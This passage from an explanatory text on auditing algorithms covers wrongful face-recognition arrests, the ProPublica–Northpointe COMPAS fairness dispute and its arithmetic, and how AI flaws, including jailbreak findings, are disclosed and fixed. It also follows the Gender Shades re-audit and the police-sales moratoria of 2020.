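The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition matches as of March 2026, most of them of Black people. In June, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (CBS News, 2026) put the number at over a dozen. Both are minimum counts, because someone who doesn't know that police used face recognition can't report it as the cause.

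Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The software had listed him as a possible match for a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police then steered the victim towards identifying him. Under the New York police department's rules, a match is only an investigative lead. Officers there arrested Trevis Williams after the victim in that case picked him from a photo line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

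A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. US Marshals arrested her in July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as enough to arrest her without corroborating evidence, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026).

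In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar lawsuit to proceed. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity.

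These cases confirm that false matches can put innocent people in jail, but we can't tell from them how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. The number of false matches in a group also depends on how often police search for its members and how many of them are in the database. If an algorithm is equally accurate for two groups, but police search for one twice as often and hold twice as many photographs of its members, that group will have about four times as many false matches.

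Human reviewers don't reliably catch the software's mistakes. The Federation cites studies in which people missed many of them, partly because the faces that software misidentifies are also hard for people to recognise. People are also worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. To find out whom police face recognition harms, an auditor would therefore need the department's search logs, its database and the outcome of each match, as well as the algorithm's error rates.

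## Choosing the measure of error: the COMPAS recidivism score

A COMPAS score concerns what a defendant will do over the next two years, so nobody knows the right answer when the score is given, whereas the Gender Shades auditors knew it for every face they tested. Even after the two years, a score of 7 out of 10 isn't clearly right or wrong about any one person. An auditor has to decide what counts as an error and which people to include when calculating an error rate. In 2016 ProPublica and the vendor, Northpointe, included different people in their error rates and drew opposite conclusions about racial bias from the same records.

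### What COMPAS scores were for

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The items include fights at school, friends' drug use and whether a parent went to prison, but not race. The software produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, violent reoffending and failing to appear in court. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, keeps the calculation secret and labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

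Courts in different places used the scores for different decisions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that made the audit famous, describes two of these uses. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 to help judges decide whom to release before trial, hoping to relieve its crowded jails. The county did not use the scores at sentencing, but Wisconsin attached them to the reports that judges read before passing sentence.

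Earlier studies had tested whether the scores predicted reoffending but had seldom looked closely at race. Researchers at Florida State University examined Broward's use of COMPAS in 2010 and found it about equally accurate for defendants of different races. They did not check whether it made different kinds of mistakes for each race, which ProPublica went on to examine.

### How ProPublica built its data

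ProPublica did not need Northpointe's help to get the COMPAS scores, because Florida has strong open-records laws. The Broward sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), the team kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, since that was the county's main use of COMPAS. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Some matches were wrong because clerks sometimes mistype names and dates. The team found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400.

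ProPublica took its definition of reoffending from Northpointe's documents. A person counted as a reoffender if police arrested and booked them for a new crime within two years of the score. Traffic tickets and missed court dates did not count. This section uses "reoffended" in the same sense, which leaves out the many offenders who are never caught. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more readily than offenders of another, every comparison below is off by an unknown amount.

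The team also needed a cut-off, because an error rate requires a yes-or-no prediction and COMPAS gives three labels. They grouped medium with high because, according to Northpointe's practitioner guide, supervision agencies are more interested in both than in low scores.

### Two tables and two ways to read them

ProPublica had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people, or so it believed. These are the counts for the 3,696 Black defendants among them:

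| Black defendants | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

And for the 2,454 white defendants:

| White defendants | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| Reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

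ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they reoffended, then compared how COMPAS had labelled them. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants as medium or high risk, giving false positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 532 of 1,901 Black defendants and 461 of 966 white defendants, giving false negative rates of 28.0% and 47.7%. COMPAS's errors therefore tended to overstate risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

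Northpointe used the same tables to calculate the share of defendants with a medium or high score who reoffended, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). It was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). By this measure, a medium or high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and the small difference, if anything, favoured Black defendants.

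Both sets of percentages are correct, but they are shares of different groups, and people who mix them up make false statements. ProPublica did this when it defended its work, writing that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants had been misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are actually the shares of defendants who did not reoffend but had been rated higher-risk. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend.

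### The vendor's case and ProPublica's answer

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of racial bias "unequivocally". Northpointe's main argument was about what a judge can use. A judge sees a score and doesn't know who will reoffend, so the useful fact is how often people with that score do. Error rates that start from the outcome were, in the company's words, of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It said that the gap ProPublica had found was what one should expect from an unbiased score when one group has a higher rate of arrest.

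ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, because it took only the judge's perspective. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, and that chance was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

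Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, saying that counting medium scores as well as high ones inflated the false positive rate. When Larson and colleagues counted only high scores as a flag, the rates did fall, to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three.

ProPublica's other main evidence was a regression, a statistical model that compares people who are alike in several respects. After allowing for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, the team reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The published coefficients show that this figure is specific to men aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend. Among these men, the estimated chance of a medium or high score was about 18% for white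 defendants and 26% for Black defendants. The relative increase would be smaller for people who were already likely to get such a score. The model also left out factors used in the score, such as employment and education, so it can't show that race itself raised anyone's score.

One argument in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* misinterprets likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score should change the odds that a defendant will reoffend. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. But in its own tables, 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants. A higher score did raise the odds more for white defendants, although their odds were lower to begin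 with.

### The criminologists' critique

The most detailed outside attack came from three researchers in criminal justice. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants, using a standard from educational testing. Like the researchers who audited the US health algorithm, they asked whether the same score went with the same outcomes in both groups. It mostly did:

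| COMPAS label | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Adding a defendant's race to a model that already included the COMPAS score did not significantly improve its predictions of reoffending. The score also ranked Black and white defendants about equally well. In a randomly chosen pair of one reoffender and one non-reoffender of the same race, the reoffender had the higher score about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 69% for white defendants.

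Flores and colleagues made several other criticisms, some stronger than others. They were right that ProPublica relied on a weak result. Larson and colleagues had tested whether the difference between a low and a high score meant less for Black defendants. The p-value was 0.0574, just above the usual 0.05 threshold even with more than 10,000 people in the sample, but they still concluded that the score performed differently by race.

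They also objected that the recidivism scales were designed for people on probation or parole, so testing them on defendants awaiting trial was a mistake. Northpointe had a separate pretrial scale, which Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) traces to a sample of 2,831 felony defendants from a study in Kent County, Michigan. But Broward gave its judges the recidivism scores as well. If those scores don't suit defendants awaiting trial, the county was at fault for using them, which is a good reason to audit how it used them.

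The critics' own figures are consistent with ProPublica's central finding. In their reanalysis, the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones at both cut-offs: 42% versus 22% at the lower one, and 14% versus 5% at the higher. Flores and colleagues nevertheless wrote that ProPublica had discredited its main finding by reducing three risk categories to two, and that their reanalysis cast further doubt on it.

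By their standard, COMPAS did have a problem, but it concerned sex rather than race. Larson and colleagues found that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who interpreted a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

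### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that the dispute did not come from a flaw in COMPAS that a better formula could fix. Her argument relies only on the counts in a table like those above.

Take a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, meaning that a share *p* of them reoffend.

1. There are *Np* reoffenders, and the tool flags all but the false negatives, so it correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) people.
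2. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and the number of wrong flags is *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who did not reoffend, which is *N*(1 − *p*).

*N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit, as any correctly added table must:

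- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

(The 44.9% that ProPublica published comes from rounding 44.847% twice.)

The first number in each line depends only on the base rate, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a vendor made the other two numbers the same for both groups, a flag would be equally reliable in each and the tool would miss the same share of reoffenders. The false positive rate for Black defendants would still be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants (1.059/0.649). If both groups had COMPAS's overall PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so most of the gap that ProPublica reported would remain.

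The tool flags more people in a group with more reoffenders. If the same share of flags is wrong in each group, that group has more wrong flags spread over fewer non-reoffenders, so its false positive rate is higher. The only exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, because (1 − PPV) and the false positive rate are then zero in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result at about the same time for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration: in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too.

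A few lines of algebra show why the three conflict. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Call the average score of its reoffenders *x* and that of its non-reoffenders *y*. Then

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning the tool predicts everyone perfectly. Otherwise the groups must have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their theorem covers any method of assigning risk, so a judge who estimated risk without software would face the same conflict.

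### Choosing between them

An auditor can't require every measure of error to be equal across groups, so the choice of measure depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties is then the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a flag meant twelve months in jail and no flag meant none, then at the rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in jail on average than their white counterparts. If a flag meant a place in a drug treatment programme that people wanted, the same difference in rates would favour Black defendants, and the auditor should worry more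 about the people the tool missed.

Broward used the scores to decide who could go home before trial, so ProPublica had good reason to look at false positives. Northpointe's measure still matters, because a judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. But it is a weak guarantee by itself, because a tool that gave every Black defendant a 51% risk and every white defendant a 39% risk would be perfectly calibrated in Broward without using any information about what they had done.

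The arithmetic also doesn't justify the whole gap, because a vendor can choose where to accept the imbalance. One option Chouldechova describes is to keep the PPV equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, but this would mean giving low scores to around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. Another is to let the PPV differ, for instance by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. She thinks this may be preferable in some cases, since even a small difference in PPV allows much more freedom over error rates. But two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, and many people would call that discrimination.

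She also tested whether the gap arose because Black defendants in the data had longer criminal records. The gap persisted among defendants with few prior offences and among defendants charged only with misdemeanours. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge. So measured differences in criminal history explain part of the gap, and something else that goes into the score or the arrest data explains the rest.

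### A data error that went unnoticed for three years

ProPublica published its data and calculations, and the data became a standard dataset for research on algorithmic fairness. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious mistake in it. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica correctly dropped people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but it kept those who had.

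This left 998 reoffenders in the data who should not have been there. Without them the overall base rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein's corrected figures for each group show which results depended on the mistake:

| Measure | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
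| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added none of those. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders had scores similar to those of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The two standards also still conflict, because the base rates remain unequal.

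Other claims hold up less well in the corrected data. ProPublica had argued that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk, because it flagged 35% of them while 39% reoffended. In the corrected data it flagged 32% and 30% reoffended, so the apparent underestimate disappears. For Black defendants the overestimate grows, with 57% flagged and 43% reoffending. The correction also weakens Northpointe's figures, because flags were less reliable than either side had thought. Slightly more than half of flagged white defendants did not reoffend.

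Northpointe had searched this dataset for faults, as had Flores and colleagues, but neither noticed the mistake. Barenstein found it by plotting the number of people against the date of their score. A chart makes it obvious that everyone in the data scored after 1 April 2014 was a reoffender.

### Untrained people and a two-variable rule

The argument over fairness had left aside whether COMPAS predicted well enough to be worth using. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. The study recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which gave sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. COMPAS was also no fairer than the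 participants, which is less surprising given the theorem.

Dressel and Farid also built a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions, and it predicted about as well as COMPAS. They contrasted these two inputs with the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* calls the comparison highly misleading, because most of those items assess what help a person needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make COMPAS any more accurate. A county that wanted only the risk score could have got predictions about as good from two numbers in its own files, with a formula that any defence lawyer could check.

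How COMPAS compared with untrained people depended on the set-up of the experiment. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with 645 participants and got nearly the same result. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which judges seldom learn, and nearly half of the defendants in their sample had reoffended. Lin and colleagues then asked about violent reoffending, which had a base rate of 11%, and tested participants with and without feedback. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and participants 83% with feedback and 60% without it.

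Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have matched that 89%, so Lin and colleagues also measured how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. In one test they used a rival tool, the LSI-R, and gave participants 15 facts about each offender. The half of the offenders whom participants thought riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, hardly better than chance, while the half that the LSI-R ranked riskiest included 74%. Statistical tools seem to beat unaided judgement when information is plentiful and feedback is absent, as is usual in court.

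The same caution applies to COMPAS's 65% accuracy. In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS was right 66% of the time, while predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been right 64% of the time. COMPAS still separated people usefully, since about 52% of those it flagged reoffended, compared with 24% of the rest. ProPublica complained that only 20% of people flagged for violence went on to commit a violent crime. That figure also needs to be compared with the rate among people COMPAS did not flag, which was 8%.

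### From scores to decisions in court

ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, but did not show that the scores kept Black defendants in jail longer. Angwin and colleagues report a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial, but note that people with high scores may also be poorer and less able to pay bail. The judge who ran most of Broward's release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Later writers have sometimes gone beyond this evidence. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), a review of regulation, states that more white reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole because of the scores' errors, although ProPublica did not test this and Broward did not use the scores for sentencing.

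The clearest evidence that a COMPAS score changed someone's punishment comes from one Wisconsin case. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Zilly appealed, and Tim Brennan, the creator of COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that originally if he had not seen the score.

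On 13 July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on the use of COMPAS scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis had been charged with driving a stolen car and fleeing from police, and the trial judge had cited his high score when sentencing him to prison. According to Midpage's case summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, he argued that this violated his right to due process on three grounds, none of which was racial bias: he could not examine the secret calculation, the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took account of his sex.

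In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the decision against Loomis, whose trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court held that judges may consider the scores. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court also required the scores to come with written warnings about their limitations, and cited ProPublica's investigation. The audit thus influenced a ruling on a different use of COMPAS in a different state within two months, although it had not settled the argument about bias.

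The vendor, equivant, took the ruling as a victory. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* stresses that the decision was unanimous and that Wisconsin could keep using COMPAS to help judges with sentencing. Northpointe had given ProPublica only the basics of its formula, and because Loomis lost on his first ground, the company did not have to show him the rest.

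## Reporting the findings and checking that the flaw is fixed

ProPublica's COMPAS data contained a serious mistake that nobody noticed for three years. Auditors are better off finding such mistakes before they publish, because a company can use one published error to dismiss the rest of their findings. After an audit, they therefore start by reproducing the result. They then notify the company, give it time to respond, publish their findings with the methods and data, and later test the system again.

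### From the first result to the re-test

Ideally, someone who took no part in the original analysis repeats it from the raw data. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer is weak evidence, and the company may not be able to reproduce it. A report that the chatbot failed in 14 of 200 attempts gives the company a rate to check. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers also want to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and from which country, but that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

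Gender Shades, the audit of three companies' gender classifiers, followed a timetable modelled on practice in software security (Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing*, 2019). Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017, with the companies' names removed. The New York Times published the findings and the names on 9 February 2018, so the companies had 52 days to respond. IBM had already begun updating its product, and Buolamwini presented IBM's new results alongside her own.

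Security researchers often keep a flaw secret for a few months because criminals could exploit it before the company fixes it. That reason seldom applies to a finding of bias. Knowing that a hospital's algorithm underestimates how sick Black patients are doesn't help anyone attack the hospital, and every month of delay leaves more of those patients without extra care. The company still needs time to point out errors in the audit, but a few weeks will often be enough. The company may also use that time to change the system or threaten a lawsuit, so auditors should finish collecting their evidence before they notify it.

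### Why AI flaws are harder to report than software flaws

Software security has developed its practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure over about 30 years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). A researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets enough time to fix the flaw, and then the public learns of it. A shared catalogue, CVE, lists publicly known flaws, and a companion system scores their severity. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports since 1988 and arranges fixes among all the affected vendors. Under this system, no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

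AI has no settled rules of this kind. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop talk in which Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, said that software security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that his own practice with AI was ad hoc. A flaw in a model offered through an API also affects every business that has built a product on that model. If a bank's chatbot malfunctions, the bank, the firm that built the chatbot and the model's developer may each think that one of the others should fix it.

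Sometimes nobody can fix the flaw everywhere. The developer of an openly available model can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The auditor can then only warn the users and regulators it can find.

A company may also deny that there is anything to fix. Northpointe rejected ProPublica's finding of racial bias, and a severity score could not have settled which measure of error was right. Ghosh told the same workshop that the framework he and his colleagues had designed for AI flaws includes an adjudication process.

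In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that people who found ways around the safeguards on leading AI models still had difficulty reporting what they found. Many developers had no official channel for these reports. OpenAI and Anthropic ran programmes that paid for some of them, but participants had to sign confidentiality agreements that could stop them from ever publishing their findings or warning other developers. Companies also graded the severity of their own flaws, often by unpublished criteria. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had reported a serious flaw to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has since opened a better channel for one kind of cybersecurity flaw. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers.

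### Flaw reports and a coordination centre

More than 30 AI researchers proposed a remedy in 2025, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts: safe harbours for researchers, a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The form would record what a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. The centre would pass reports to everyone affected and keep a public record of known flaws and of developers' efforts to fix them.

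*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a centre could distribute reports. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity.

The main result of the proposal so far is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that some of the same researchers released in July 2026. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling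 in forms.

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs anyone reporting such material to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reporters must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests who should receive it.

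The tool launched as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it leads to more reports or faster handling. By default it doesn't store the reports, so it is not the public record of flaws and fixes that the 2025 proposal called for. It also covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out many systems that outsiders audit, such as criminal risk scores. Auditors of those systems still have to work out whether to approach the vendor, the public body using the system or a regulator.

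### Whether naming companies makes them improve

If a report goes unanswered, auditors can still publicize their findings. Raji and Buolamwini ran the best-known test of whether publicity works. On 21 August 2018, they repeated the Gender Shades test on new versions of products from the three companies named in the first audit, and on products from Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered.

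| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Days from notice to new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | |

The three named companies had cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. All three had released their new versions within seven months of the notice. Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%, both higher than those of the three named companies.

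Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't conclude that being named made the difference. If Kairos's error on darker-skinned women had been 41% that year, its product would have improved by 18.5 points, slightly more than IBM's. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't say how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

Publicity had also reached the companies that Gender Shades did not name. Kairos's chief executive had responded publicly to the audit, which was one reason Raji and Buolamwini chose the company for the second test. If the first audit led Kairos to improve, the comparison understates the effect of publicity. The five companies also differed in size, customers and technology, and five are too few for such differences to average out.

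There is better evidence that the audit influenced IBM and Microsoft, since both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Their products also improved most on the group for which the audit had found the highest error rates. Part of that difference was inevitable, because IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was already 0.3% and could hardly fall further.

Even for these two companies, the study can't separate the effect of being named from the effect of the private notice. IBM released its new version only two weeks after the newspaper article, so it had probably started work before the public knew about the findings. It might have done so even if Buolamwini and Gebru had never intended to publish, or only because it knew that they would.

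A stronger test would be to measure a few dozen companies' products, publicly name a random half of the companies, and measure all the products again a year later. But the auditors would have to hide half their findings from customers and the people affected, and few would be willing to do that.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon disputed the results in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, a blog post by Matt Wood, who managed AI at AWS, the company's cloud computing division. He wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version, since Amazon had significantly improved the product in November 2018. This was a fair warning to anyone buying it in 2019, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the researchers measured in August 2018.

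Wood also objected that gender classification is not face matching, as NIST's researchers later did in response to Gender Shades. But Amazon sold gender classification too, and the audit measured how well it worked. His complaint that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold had some merit, because a tester who ignores low-confidence answers will find fewer mistakes. However, the 99% threshold he recommended for police applied to face matching.

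Amazon ran its own test on photographs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant differences between the groups in gender classification. That many photographs would reveal a difference of a few percentage points, so a gap like the one in the audit would have been obvious. The new version may have been much better, or the photographs may have been easier to classify than the audit's. Outsiders could not tell which, because the post gave neither the photographs nor the error rates. Wood said that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate.

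### The sales moratoria of 2020

The largest commercial changes came in June 2020, more than two years after Gender Shades. IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its technology. Microsoft also said it would not sell face recognition to the police until there was a federal law governing it. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits Buolamwini and Raji's research and years of pressure from campaigners and investors for Amazon's decision.

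The timing suggests that another cause was at least as important. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and protests against racism in policing had spread across the United States. Pisani (2020) reports in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not say why it was acting then. The audits had given campaigners evidence against the companies, but Amazon had kept selling facial recognition to the police for more than a year after seeing the audit results for its product.

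Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, according to the ACLU (2021). The moratorium was narrower than many people assumed. In January 2024, a government inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition, the audited Amazon product, to find things like weapons and nudity in images. Amazon replied that the moratorium had only ever applied to police departments using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that this condition first appeared in the product's terms about two weeks after Amazon announced the moratorium, and that the announcement had referred simply to "police use". The FBI would not say whether it could use the face recognition features.

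Amazon had said it hoped the one-year pause would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. More than six years later, members of Congress are still trying to pass a federal moratorium and reintroduced their bill on 25 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*).

### How often audits lead to change

Gender Shades is a famous success and unusual, so it is weak evidence about the typical audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022, mostly audits but also some papers about auditing itself, and compared them with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They concluded that only some audits achieve the accountability the auditors want. The comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't give a percentage.

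| Auditor | Typical results |
|---|---|
| Journalists | Regulatory action, lawsuits and changes to the systems; the strongest record |
| Campaign groups | Court victories, moratoria, abandoned systems and news coverage |
| Governments | Fines, where the agency has the power to impose them, and new standards |
| Academics | Often unclear; news coverage and occasional changes to the systems |
| Consultancies | Mostly unclear or not stated |

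Some of the successes were substantial. The ACLU won an injunction in Idaho against cuts to disability support that an algorithm had determined. The non-profit law firm Foxglove helped end the UK's use of one algorithm to grade school-leavers and another to sort visa applications. By contrast, academics rarely asked for a specific change. The word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms.

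The ranking probably exaggerates the difference between journalists and academics. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings for every academic audit they could find, but for journalism they examined only two prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. Academics would also have looked more successful if the sample had covered only the two best-known university groups. Academic audits may also take years to have an effect, and the search left out journals such as *Science*, which published the influential audit of the US health algorithm.

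Birhane and colleagues found that an audit's goal, its scope and how the auditors communicated the results mattered more than its timing or the auditor's relationship to the company. They advise auditors to name their target and say what they want it to do, since a company can more easily ignore a general complaint about bias. This advice is plausible, but part of their evidence is *Actionable Auditing*, which shares an author, Raji, with their own paper.

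### Fixing the test instead of the product

Once auditors publish a test, a company can adjust its product to pass it. Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared their collection of faces with any company before the re-test, but their paper described it well enough for others to rebuild it from the parliaments' websites. Raji and Buolamwini therefore warn that the improved products might do worse on other faces.

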